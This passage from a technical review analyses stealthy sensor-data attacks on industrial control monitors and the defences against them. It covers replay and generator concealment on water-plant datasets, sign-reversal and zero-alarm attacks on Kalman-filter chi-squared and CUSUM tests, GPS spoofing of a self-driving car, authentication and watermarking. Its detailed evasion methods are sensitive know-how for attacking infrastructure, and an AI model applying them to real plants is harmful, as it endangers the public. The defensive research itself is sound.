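Replay did at least as well as the other two attacks and needed no computation. The limit described earlier applies to any detector, so full replay should set off alarms only at the false-alarm rate. The 7% on WADI is higher, perhaps because a few of the replayed stretches were unusual. With only 15 attacks, one such stretch could account for most of the difference.

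The optimised attack took an average of 2.3 seconds per reading on BATADAL and 0.6 seconds on WADI. The WADI times varied enough that some readings probably took longer than the one second available. The generator took 2 to 5 milliseconds. In the one WADI attack that Erba and colleagues plotted, the optimised readings scored just below the threshold, while the generator's readings scored close to zero for most of the attack. A small, secret reduction in the threshold might therefore catch the optimised attack but would probably miss the generator's readings.

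The generator worked with little data. With a tenth of the normal WADI recordings, it reduced recall to 0.24, a better result for the attacker than the 0.31 it reached with all of them. With a twentieth of the recordings (about 16 hours), the paper reports a recall of 0.24 in its results section but 0.50 in an appendix.

### Control of some channels

On WADI, recall depended as follows on how many channels the attacker could write to:

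| Channels controlled (of 82) | Replay | Optimised attack | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With 30 replayed channels, the detector flagged 89% of the attack, compared with 68% when the attacker hid nothing. The replayed channels carried readings from an ordinary day while the other 52 showed the attack, so the usual relations between the two groups no longer held. The effect was stronger on BATADAL, where replaying 25 of the 43 channels raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Replay helped the attacker there only when they controlled about 40 channels.

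The optimised attack uses values that fit the channels the attacker can't change. With four WADI channels it cut recall to 0.12, and with 15 it did as well as with all 82. Four channels can be enough because the detector averages the squared error over all channels. If a physical attack produces large errors in only a few of them, reducing those errors brings the average back below the threshold.

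These figures assume an attacker who happens to control useful channels. Erba and colleagues picked the channels for each attack based on which ones the unrestricted attack had changed most often, but a real intruder would have to work with whatever channels were within reach. The replay attack used the channels chosen for the optimised attack, and these may not have been the best set for replay.

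Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the channels, but their WADI results don't support this as a general rule. Recall fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the attacker controlled 70 of the 82 channels (85%), and it also fell with ten channels or fewer. Replay raised recall only when the attacker controlled between about 15 and 60 channels.

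They also tested a more realistic restriction, in which the attacker controls the sensors connected to a single controller:

| Data set | No concealment | Replay | Optimised attack | Learned generator | Generator that can read only that controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The WADI replay result of 0.64 is a slight decrease from 0.68, although the text describes it as an increase. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of one of the network's nine controllers cut recall to 0.36, so the choice of channels matters as well as the number. One controller's sensors usually measure the same part of the process, so replaying them together preserves many of the relations between them.

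The last column shows that reading data from the rest of the plant helped the generator only a little on BATADAL and somewhat more on WADI. WADI has just three controllers, so an attacker who controls one may have access to a large part of the system.

### Other detectors and a live trial

The generator doesn't query the detector, so Erba and colleagues could use the same false readings against other models. They built two more reconstruction detectors for BATADAL from published descriptions: an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier readings, and a CNN, which detects short patterns in the data. With full control, the generator cut the LSTM's recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and the CNN's from 0.67 to 0.18. With control of four channels, recall was 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the CNN. Full replay reduced recall to zero for both.

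Replaying 35 of the 43 channels slightly raised the recall of both detectors, but replaying 40 reduced it to 0.26 and 0.32. All three detectors therefore had similar weaknesses, though they were trained on the same data and scored readings the same way.

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks also transfer between detectors of a different kind, classifiers trained on examples of both normal and abnormal data. It tested six of these classifiers with attacks designed on a substitute network, without access to the target. On data from electric-vehicle charging, the strongest attacks reduced one tree-based classifier's recall from 0.92 to about 0.84 at a perturbation limit of 0.11, and to about 0.69 at 0.31. These declines are much smaller than those on the water data. However, the experiment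 does not replicate the water tests, because the attackers could change only continuous channels and the anomalies in the charging data were random alterations.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the WADI testbed itself, where 62 sensors reported every ten seconds. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation. During seven further hours without an attack, it raised two ten-minute false alarms, which together covered almost 5% of that time.

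They then interfered with the testbed's pumps and valves in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, and none when either the optimised attack or the generator was used to hide them. The trial shows that both attacks are fast enough to use on a running process. It doesn't show how hard it would be to intercept a plant's data, because the team simulated the falsification of the sensor values. It also gave the attacker control of every channel.

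### False readings that have to cause the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They also assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but their attacker had to send the same false readings to both the controller and the monitor.

Kravchik and Shabtai took 18 SWaT attacks that rely on false sensor readings and searched for altered versions that the detector would accept. In one of these attacks, a false high reading makes the controller drain a tank. Against a neural network that monitored only the tank's level, the search found readings that stayed high enough to empty the tank and still matched the network's predictions. When they added one more channel to the model, the search produced readings that passed the detector but would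 no longer empty the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result. In some other attacks, the search failed even against a model of one channel. When they limited the changes to 0.05, on a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1, every search failed.

The two studies disagree mainly because their attackers use false readings for different purposes. Suppose both want a tank to overflow. Erba and colleagues' attacker has already opened the inlet valve by other means, so the false readings only have to look normal. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker has to make the controller open the valve by reporting a low level. As water flows in, the attacker has to keep reporting a low level, which contradicts the true flow readings. In the maximisation problem from the first section, the harm H depends on the false reading only for Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker.

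Kravchik and Shabtai consider their attacker more realistic because sensors are often spread over a wide area, while the controller and its network are better protected. That may be true of many plants, but Stuxnet damaged equipment and falsified the reports separately, which is the kind of attack Erba and colleagues assume.

Kravchik and Shabtai's evidence for robustness is also weaker than it first appears. Their published search starts from the original attack and changes it to reduce the detector's error. It has no term that rewards keeping the physical effect, so it is not surprising that the effect sometimes disappeared. A search that balanced the two aims might have found readings that still did some damage, though less than the original attack. They acknowledge that they worked only with recorded data, so they couldn't observe how the plant would have responded, and that other attacks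 might succeed where these failed.

Some attackers have succeeded under similar conditions. Kravchik and Shabtai cite *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), in which false sensor readings brought a reactor to a dangerous pressure and neither a linear model nor a neural network flagged them. In Urbina and colleagues' pH experiment, the attacker also did harm without triggering an alarm. Joint monitoring probably makes such attacks harder, but the 18 searches don't establish that it prevents them.

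### Constant values and random noise

The optimised attack and the generator both need some preparation. Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether an attacker who doesn't know the physics of the process or the detector's threshold could succeed with much cruder false readings. They tried replay, a constant equal to each sensor's average or median, and Gaussian noise with the sensor's usual mean and standard deviation.

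They tested four detectors. PASAD, the per-channel detector mentioned in the first section, monitored a SWaT tank level. A second detector learned rules from BATADAL data about which sensor and actuator values occur together. The third predicted one BATADAL pressure sensor from its own recent values and added up the errors over time. The fourth was a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal examples. It used three sensors from a SWaT simulator, each read at two times 100 steps apart. With every monitored sensor under the attacker's control, recall was:

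| Detector | No concealment | Replay | Constant | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Learned rules | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Prediction errors | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the four detectors accepted sensor readings that never changed, though these would look wrong to a person watching the screen. The rules mostly describe what should happen when something changes, so they had nothing to check when every channel stayed constant. The prediction model forecasts that a steady sensor will remain steady, so it made almost no errors. A Mahalanobis check on single readings would also accept a reading with every channel at its mean.

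Gaussian noise often failed to conceal attacks because it jumps between readings in a way the real process does not. Reducing the noise's standard deviation by a fifth lowered the prediction detector's recall to 0.05.

The rule-based detector was also vulnerable to an attacker with limited access. Replaying or freezing only four of the 43 channels reduced its recall to 0.01, but replaying four channels on the same BATADAL network slightly increased the autoencoder's recall. A small replay attack can therefore evade one joint monitor and trigger another, depending on which relations each has learned.

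The support vector machine resisted every attack except full replay. Replaying one of its three sensors left recall at 0.96, and replaying two left it at 0.77. Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained it without the later reading from each sensor, and a constant-value attack reduced recall from 0.99 to zero. When they retrained it on readings from one sensor at two times, all the attacks succeeded. The detector's resistance therefore depended on checking both the relations between sensors and their changes over time.

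That result comes from an easier setting than the others, with three simulated channels and abnormal examples to learn from. Operators of real plants rarely have such examples. The baseline figures for the other detectors are also uncertain. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on SWaT or WADI. For PASAD, they read the threshold off a graph.

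### Flaws in the benchmarks

The recall before concealment is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data. Many SWaT channels have different distributions in the training and test recordings even without an attack. Kravchik and Shabtai removed such channels to avoid false alarms, and dropped twelve unstable channels from WADI. Kravchik and Shabtai's version of PCA reached a recall of 0.571 on WADI, compared with 0.056 in an earlier study, and they credit much of the improvement to removing those channels.

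When test data are available, they recommend choosing the channels by comparing the training and test sets. An operator who installs a monitor today doesn't have next month's readings to compare, so results obtained this way may be too optimistic. When there are no test data, they suggest comparing two halves of the training data, but a channel can be stable through training and drift afterwards.

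Simulated data avoid most of this trouble, which makes detection look easier. In the simulated BATADAL dataset, all but one of the channels had closely matching distributions in training and testing. Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.92 on BATADAL, 0.84 on SWaT and 0.75 on WADI. WADI's creators told them that the testbed has irregular demand and faulty and noisy sensors, so the lower scores on it may be closer to what a detector would achieve in a real plant.

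The simulation also contains errors that could help a detector. In one BATADAL attack meant to make a tank overflow, the readings return to their usual cycle as soon as the attack ends, although a real tank would still be too full. The organisers reported replaying a valve's status during that attack, but Kravchik and Shabtai found that the recording shows its true state. Their autoencoder detected all seven attacks in the competition's test set despite the replayed readings, partly through related channels the attackers had not altered. This independently supports the finding that partial replay can leave an attack visible.

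The SWaT attackers usually did not try to hide the physical effects of their attacks. Many relations between the channels are also close to linear. PCA applied to seven successive records at a time had an F1 score of 0.88, slightly higher than the autoencoder's. A high score on SWaT therefore shows that a detector can find unconcealed attacks, and a simple linear model may be enough for that.

### How scoring rules change the result

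*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than twenty ways of scoring a detector. In the simplest, point-wise scoring, each time step is scored separately. Another widely used rule, point adjustment, gives the detector credit for an entire attack if it flags at least one moment of it, on the reasoning that one alarm may be enough to send someone to look.

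Point adjustment can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a program ignores the sensors and flags each second at random with a probability of 1%. Its chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack is

$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 0.998$$

Suppose two days of data contain 15 such attacks, roughly as in WADI. With point adjustment, the random program has a recall of about 0.998, a precision of 0.85 and an F1 score of about 0.92. When each second is scored separately, its F1 score is below 0.02. Yang and colleagues found in their own experiments that point adjustment does little to stop random predictions from getting inflated scores, and that scoring rules differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random ones.

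Erba and colleagues' recall figures, which are scored second by second, also don't show how many attacks stayed hidden. A recall of 0.12 on WADI could mean that the detector caught about two of the 15 attacks in full and missed the rest, or that it flagged 12% of every attack. In the second case, an operator would have received an alarm during every attack, so none would have stayed hidden. For their live trial, Erba and colleagues do report whether the detector caught each attack, but the trial covered only five attacks, and the detector had missed one of those even without concealment.

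## Attacks spread over time against chi-squared monitors in control systems

Control engineers usually apply the chi-squared test to the error in predicting a reading instead of to the reading itself. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the machine's state, such as its levels and temperatures. At each step it predicts the next reading from a model of the process, compares the prediction with the reading that arrives, and corrects its estimate by some fraction of the difference. That difference is the prediction error r. The model also gives its normal covariance Σ, so the monitor can compute

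$$D^2 = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

and raise an alarm when D² exceeds the usual chi-squared threshold for d sensors.

The filter corrects its estimate with false readings as well as true ones. An attacker can therefore introduce an error at every step that is too small for the test to detect, and these errors will add up in the estimate.

### Zero-alarm, hidden and linear attacks

Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, assume an attacker who knows the process model, the filter and the threshold, and can read and change every sensor measurement. This attacker can replace the true prediction error with any vector.

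A zero-alarm attack keeps every D² at or below the threshold. This stops the monitor's usual false alarms, and an operator might notice their absence. A hidden attack avoids this by raising alarms at the same rate as normal operation.

A linear attack transforms the prediction errors instead of replacing them. It sends Tr + n, where T is a matrix and n is Gaussian noise that the attacker adds. If the attacker chooses them so that

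$$T\,\Sigma\,T^{\top} + \Sigma_n = \Sigma$$

with Σ_n the covariance of the added noise, then Gaussian prediction errors keep their normal distribution, and so does D². The simplest case is the sign reversal mentioned earlier, which adds no noise:

$$(-r)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(-r) = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

D² for each reading is then the same as it would be without the attack, so the test raises the same alarms. But the filter corrects its estimate in the wrong direction each time.

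### A one-variable example

Let x be the deviation of a tank's level from its set point in centimetres, and suppose a fraction a of it carries over from one second to the next. The filter multiplies its estimate by a and adds L = 0.2 times the prediction error, which normally has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If e is the true level minus the estimate, then

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k - L\,r_k + v_k$$

where v is random disturbance. In normal operation, r contains e itself, so the second term shrinks the error. A zero-alarm attack removes this correction and holds r at the largest value that passes, 2.58 cm for a 1% false-alarm rate. Each reading then pushes the estimate off by a further 0.2 × 2.58, or about 0.52 cm. The total depends on a:

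| Carry-over (a) | Added error after 10 readings | After 60 readings | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (stable) | 3.4 cm | 5.1 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 1 (no natural return) | 5.2 cm | 31 cm | none |
| 1.05 (unstable) | 6.5 cm | 182 cm | none |

In the stable process, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total can't exceed 0.52/(1 − a). With a = 1, which is typical of a tank that stores what flows in, old errors don't fade and the total grows steadily. In the unstable process, the existing error also grows at each step. A controller that holds the estimated level near its set point moves the true level away from the set point by about as much as the error.

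A cruder attacker might add a fixed bias to the sensor reading. With a = 0.9, a bias of 3 cm first shifts the prediction error by 3 cm, and the test flags 66% of such readings. As the filter absorbs part of the bias, the shift falls to 1 cm and the share flagged to about 6%, while the estimate stays 2 cm off. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simulation with three sensors. With the best bias for the attacker, D² exceeded the threshold at the start, then quickly fell below it and stayed there. A random bias that did similar damage to the estimate kept D² above the threshold.

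In *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues simulated the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with a chi-squared monitor. The attacker made the reported liquid level in a reactor drift slowly below the true level, so the controller kept adding liquid. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

### What reversing the signs achieves

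Sign reversal is much harder to detect than a steady push but does less damage, because the errors it introduces point in random directions and partly cancel. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020) gives a formula for the damage with one variable and proves that reversal is the worst attack of its kind that leaves the distribution unchanged. In the example with a = 0.9, the formula implies that the variance of the estimate's error rises 4.8-fold, which increases its standard deviation from 0.47 cm to 1.03 cm. With a = 1, the added error has a standard deviation of about 3.1 cm after 60 readings, a tenth of the error the zero-alarm attack produces.

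The attacker doesn't need to know the plant if the sensor computes the prediction errors and sends them over the network. Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation*, prove that reversing the signs of these errors then evades every detector that uses only their size, whatever their distribution and whichever ones the attacker reverses. If the sensor sends raw readings instead, the attacker would first have to reproduce the filter's predictions.

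They also show that matching the covariance is not enough to hide an attack when the noise isn't Gaussian. If an attacker halves each prediction error and adds Gaussian noise to restore the variance, the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, falls to a sixteenth of its normal value, so a test of the tails could reveal the attack. Reversing the errors leaves the kurtosis unchanged. An attacker who can alter only some readings does the most damage by choosing those with the largest errors. If the errors are Gaussian, reversing the largest 10% adds 44% as much error variance as reversing all of them. Heavier tails concentrate more of the damage in a few readings, and Mairaj ud din and colleagues found that the Gaussian formula could be off by a factor of two.

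Tests that use the signs of the prediction errors can sometimes detect reversal. They might count positive and negative errors, or test for whiteness, meaning that successive errors are uncorrelated. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026) treats these separately from tests of size for this reason. But if the errors are Gaussian and independent, their signs are already random, so no test of the prediction errors can detect the reversal. The operator then needs other evidence, such as sensors that the attacker doesn't control. Chattopadhyay and Mitra compare the estimates from different groups of sensors and report a detection probability up to 75% higher than that of an earlier method, even though the earlier method had some sensors that were known to be safe.

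An attacker who wants to steer the estimate to a chosen value must accept some risk of detection. Choraria, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal deception attack on networked vehicular cyber physical systems*, add a shift to the linear attack and adjust it while limiting the probability of an alarm. They set this limit with a loose bound based on the average of D². For one sensor and a threshold of 6.6, the bound is 15% even in normal operation, when the true alarm rate is 1%, so an attacker who relied on it would misjudge the actual risk.

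### Measuring stealth without choosing a detector

Whether an attack is zero-alarm or hidden depends on the detector. Control researchers also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of the received prediction errors, Q, with the normal one, P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]$$

Here q and p are the two densities, and the average is over attacked readings. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, as they are when the signs of Gaussian errors are reversed. For a fixed shift of Gaussian errors, it equals half the noncentrality λ. The bias-injection attack above uses this relationship to choose the direction with the smallest λ for a given amount of damage.

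If the divergence is at most ε per reading, it is at most nε over n readings. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the earlier limit on a detector with false-alarm rate α becomes

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{n\varepsilon}{2}}$$

With ε = 0.0001 and a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector can have more than a 6.5% chance of catching the attack within 60 readings, or more than a 43% chance within an hour of readings. An attack that is nearly undetectable for a minute may therefore be detectable over an hour, if the operator keeps the prediction errors and tests them together.

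### Reachable sets

The standard measure of potential harm is the reachable set, which contains every state an attack can drive the process to while staying within a given detection limit. In the one-variable example with a = 0.9, the reachable set for the error the attacker adds to the estimate is the interval from −5.2 to 5.2 cm. With several variables, the pushes allowed at each step form an ellipsoid. The process shrinks and rotates the effects of earlier pushes, and the reachable set consists of every possible sum of those effects and the latest push. Its exact shape is usually too complex to calculate, so researchers enclose it in a larger ellipsoid.

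Hidden attacks have no finite reachable set under the chi-squared test. The test records that D² exceeded the threshold but not by how much, so an attacker can make the prediction errors behind the permitted alarms as large as they like. In the tank example, a prediction error of 100 cm in one reading out of a hundred immediately moves the estimate by 20 cm, and the alarm rate stays at 1%.

Hashemi and colleagues simulated zero-alarm and hidden attacks on a stable process with two state variables, two sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among zero-alarm attacks, holding D² at the threshold produced the largest reachable set. For hidden attacks, they kept 95% of the scores at the threshold and set the rest to 100, 10, 2 or about 1.5 times the threshold. The reachable set was distinctly larger only at 10 and 100 times. An operator would probably investigate alarms that extreme, and a second,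 higher limit would catch them. The lack of a finite bound is therefore a weakness of relying on the alarm rate alone.

A reachable set can also show how urgent the danger is. In *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues calculate most of the set in advance, then centre it on the predicted state while the plant runs. If the set overlaps an unsafe region, the program estimates how soon an undetected attacker could drive the plant into that region. In their simulations of the Tennessee-Eastman process, each check took less time than the interval between readings. A warning means an attack could succeed from the current state, but it is not evidence that one is under way.

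Engineers still use reachable sets for design. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) chooses among equivalent forms of a controller to shrink the reachable set, and *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses that set to choose a detector. The results depend on the model of the process and on which sensors the attacker can write to.

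### Windowed chi-squared and CUSUM

A monitor that remembers past scores can detect a run of readings that are each just below the threshold. The windowed chi-squared detector, introduced earlier, adds up the last ℓ scores, and the cumulative sum detector, CUSUM, keeps a running total from which it subtracts a fixed amount b each time:

$$W_k = \sum_{i=k-\ell+1}^{k} D_i^2, \qquad S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + D_k^2 - b\right)$$

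CUSUM raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold, then resets S to zero. Scores average d in normal operation, so b must be at least d or S will climb even without an attack. With a CUSUM threshold of 20, the alarm comes after about five readings if scores average 4 above b, and after about forty if they average 0.5 above b.

Tunga and colleagues compared these detectors on a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors. They attacked each detector with a constant push that never triggered it. In a linear process, the damage is proportional to the push's whitened length, which follows from their settings for a 5% false-alarm rate:

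| Detector | Largest constant D² without an alarm | Whitened length | Damage relative to the single-reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 7.81 | 2.79 | 100% |
| Window of 4 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 82% |
| Window of 50 | 3.59 | 1.90 | 68% |
| CUSUM with b = 3 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 62% |

The paper's printed formula for the windowed detector mistakenly divides the push by ℓ instead of √ℓ, which would make the attack on the 50-reading window seven times too weak. The direction of the push affected the damage more than the choice of detector did. Pushing the three sensors in the most harmful combination did 2.6 times as much damage as pushing them all equally.

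Memory of this kind helps less when there are more sensors. With d sensors, the average score is d, and an attacker can always put all of it into one direction, which gives a push of whitened length √d. Compared with the single-reading test at a 1% false-alarm rate, memory reduces the attacker's maximum push by 61% with one sensor, 19% with 51 and only 5% with 1,000.

A long window also permits larger single jumps. An attacker could set 49 of the 50 prediction errors to zero and use the whole allowance on the remaining one, giving it a whitened length of 13.4. The single-reading test would catch that jump immediately, so it remains useful alongside the windowed test.

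### CUSIGN

Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, propose a detector called CUSIGN that checks only whether D² is above or below its normal median. One counter goes up by one when D² is above the median and down by one when it is below, but never falls below zero. A second counter does the opposite. Each counter sends a signal and resets when it reaches a small limit.

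In normal operation, D² is equally likely to fall on either side of the median, so the expected rate of these signals is known. With a limit of 2, each counter signals on 16.7% of readings. The monitor keeps a running average of the rate and flags a possible attack if the average becomes unusually high or low. This can detect an attack that makes the scores too small or too regular, which CUSUM isn't designed to do.

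Bonczek and Bezzo simulated a ground vehicle driving around a square with 5 m sides at 0.5 m/s for 200 seconds, with 100 readings a second. Halfway through, they added a small constant error to its speed sensor readings. In a second test, the error alternated in sign. CUSUM's alarm rate didn't reveal either attack, but CUSIGN's alarm rate left its normal range of 9.9% to 23.5% in both tests. The second test adds little to the first, because D² is the same for an error and its opposite. CUSIGN's running average has an effective length of about 100 readings, so it may need around a second to respond in this vehicle but well over a minute in a plant with one reading a second.

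They acknowledge that an attacker can change the size of D² while keeping it randomly above and below the median, so they run CUSIGN together with CUSUM. Despite its name, CUSIGN doesn't use the signs of the prediction errors, so reversing those signs evades both detectors.

### Memory of direction

An attacker can also combine sign reversal with a steady push by reversing only the negative prediction errors. This leaves every D² unchanged, so the single-reading test, the window, CUSUM and CUSIGN all behave as they would without the attack. But the filter receives only positive errors, which average 0.8 cm in the tank example. The table compares this attack with the others and gives the number of readings that the averaged test from the section on perturbation size would need to detect each one. That test averages the prediction errors before squaring them.

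| Attack | Added error, a = 0.9 | Added error after 60 readings, a = 1 | Readings needed by the averaged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D² held at 6.6, the single-reading limit | 5.2 cm | 31 cm | 2 |
| D² held at 1, the lowest possible b for CUSUM | 2.0 cm | 12 cm | 7 |
| Only negative errors reversed | 1.6 cm | 9.6 cm | about 10 |
| All errors reversed | random, typically 0.9 cm | random, typically 3.1 cm | not detectable |

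Averaging the prediction errors works because a harmful push has to stay in the same direction to accumulate. An attacker who knows the window can still choose a push small enough to pass, such as a constant 0.33 cm when the window is 60 readings. In the stable process this push adds at most 0.7 cm to the error, but with a = 1 the error grows by about 4 cm a minute without limit.

### GPS spoofing against a self-driving car

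A real filter's estimated uncertainty changes with conditions, which can give an attacker opportunities that the fixed examples leave out. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS, laser scans matched to a map, and motion-sensor data. A chi-squared test limits the influence of any position measurement too far from the current estimate.

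The researchers assumed that an attacker follows the car, controls the position its GPS receiver reports, and can track its true position. The attacker's goal was to push the car's position estimate sideways by about 0.9 m, enough to make the car leave a local road, or 2.4 m, enough to make it enter the oncoming lane. Combining sensors usually protected the car. In a search for the greatest deviation an attacker could cause at different points in a recorded drive, 71% of the results were below 0.5 m.

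A few deviations exceeded 2 m. In these cases, the filter's uncertainty was higher than usual because of sensor noise or errors in its algorithms. The chi-squared test measures distance relative to that uncertainty, so it accepted larger deviations, and the filter gave GPS more weight. The deviation then grew exponentially until the filter rejected the other sensors, whose correct positions now looked like outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

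They designed an attack that waits for these periods and tested it on six recorded drives. With the best settings and up to two minutes per attempt, it pushed the estimate off the road at least 97% of the time and into the wrong lane 91.3% of the time, taking less than 35 seconds on average. With settings chosen in advance from trial data, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The car's own steering response, or errors in the spoofed position, changed the success rates by less than 4%.

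These results concern one version of one production system, and the main tests used recorded sensor data. The other two systems examined were accurate only to 1 or 2 m, too imprecise for this kind of driving. A later paper, *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), checks the car's sideways position against a detailed map and lane markings detected by a camera. They tested the method in a driving simulator and on public data, and report that it detected spoofing in time to recover an accurate position.

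## Defences that raise the attacker's cost

The map and camera protect the self-driving car because an attacker who controls its GPS position can't write to them. Other defences make recorded data detectable or harden the detector, without changing what the attacker can access.

### Removing write access

Authentication lets a monitor check that a reading has not changed since it left its sensor. The sensor and monitor share a secret key. The sensor computes a short code from the reading, the time and the key, and sends the code with the reading. An attacker who alters the reading on the network can't compute a matching code without the key, and replaying old readings fails because their codes match earlier times.

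An authentication code can't show whether a reading was already false when the device computed the code. For example, a GPS receiver would compute a valid code for a spoofed position. If a controller computes the codes for its sensors' readings, an attacker who has seized the controller can attach a valid code to any value.

An operator who can authenticate only some channels has to choose them carefully. In Erba and colleagues' WADI tests, an attacker who controlled four well-chosen channels out of 82 cut recall to 0.12, so authenticating the other 78 would hardly have helped that detector. A second monitor that scores only the authenticated channels would avoid this problem, because the values an attacker writes to other channels can't change its score.

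In a power grid, authenticating enough meters to determine the grid's state by themselves rules out nonzero errors of the form Hc, which the residual test can't detect. Such an error must be zero on every authenticated meter, and only c = 0 satisfies this. In the 300-bus network that Liu, Ning and Reiter tested, this would take about 300 well-chosen meters out of 1,122. Small errors within the allowance for meter noise would still pass.

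Redundant sensors work in a similar way. For the three flow meters on one pipe described earlier, raising one or two of the readings by one standard deviation each gives a perturbation of whitened length 3.7, but raising all three gives only 1.0. Tampering with two meters can therefore be detected as long as the third is intact, although the alarm won't show which readings are correct. The benefit disappears if all three report through the same controller and the attacker has taken it over.

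### Watermarking the control input

Full replay also defeats a chi-squared test on prediction errors. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) shows that once the filter has adjusted to the recording, the test's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) notes an exception for systems in which the filter's errors under replay grow rather than fade, but an operator can't count on having such a system.

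Physical watermarking adds a small, secret random signal to the control input, such as the speed of a pump. Current readings respond to the current signal, and recorded readings respond to an old one. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, describe a test that works as follows:

1. At each time step k, the controller draws a random signal φ_k from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and adds it to its command.
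2. The monitor uses a model of the process to calculate how the signals so far should have moved the readings:

$$s_k = \sum_{\tau=0}^{k} C A^{\tau} B\, \varphi_{k-\tau}$$

Here A describes how the process state carries over from one step to the next, B how commands affect it, and C how the sensors measure it.

3. The monitor then considers two explanations for the reading y_k, measured from its normal mean. A current reading has mean s_k and covariance W. A replayed reading contains the response to some old signal that the monitor can't identify, so it has mean zero and covariance W + V, where V is the covariance of s.
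4. The monitor raises an alarm if the following score exceeds a threshold:

$$g_k = (y_k-s_k)^{\top}W^{-1}(y_k-s_k) - y_k^{\top}(W+V)^{-1}y_k$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the reading from the expected response, and the second is its squared distance assuming the reading is a replay. Apart from constants, g is the log-likelihood ratio of the two explanations, so comparing g with a threshold is the Neyman–Pearson test for a single reading. The threshold has to change with s_k to keep the false-alarm rate constant.

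Suppose a tank's level normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 90% of any deviation carries over to the next second. A watermark that moves the level by a random amount each second, with a standard deviation of 0.14 cm, adds 10% to the level's variance. The score g then averages 0 for current readings, 0.2 for a replay, and 0.1 for an invented reading that stays at the set point. The score's standard deviation is 0.6, much larger than these differences, so the monitor has to add up scores from many readings. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it needs about 50 independent readings for a 50% chance of detecting the replay and about 130 for a 90% chance. Readings one second apart are correlated, so detection would take longer unless the test also models that correlation.

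The watermark makes control worse all the time, whether or not there is an attack. Liu, Mo and colleagues measure this with a control cost, a weighted average of squared deviations and squared control inputs, which rises linearly with the watermark's covariance. If only the level's variance matters, the watermark in the example raises the control cost by 10%. Weakening the watermark until the increase is 1% would raise the number of readings needed for an even chance of detection from about 50 to about 540. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) reports a simulation in which a much stronger watermark raised the control cost by 40%. Liu, Mo and colleagues also mention a different scheme that marks the sensor's output and removes the mark on arrival, which avoids the increase in control cost but needs extra processing at each sensor.

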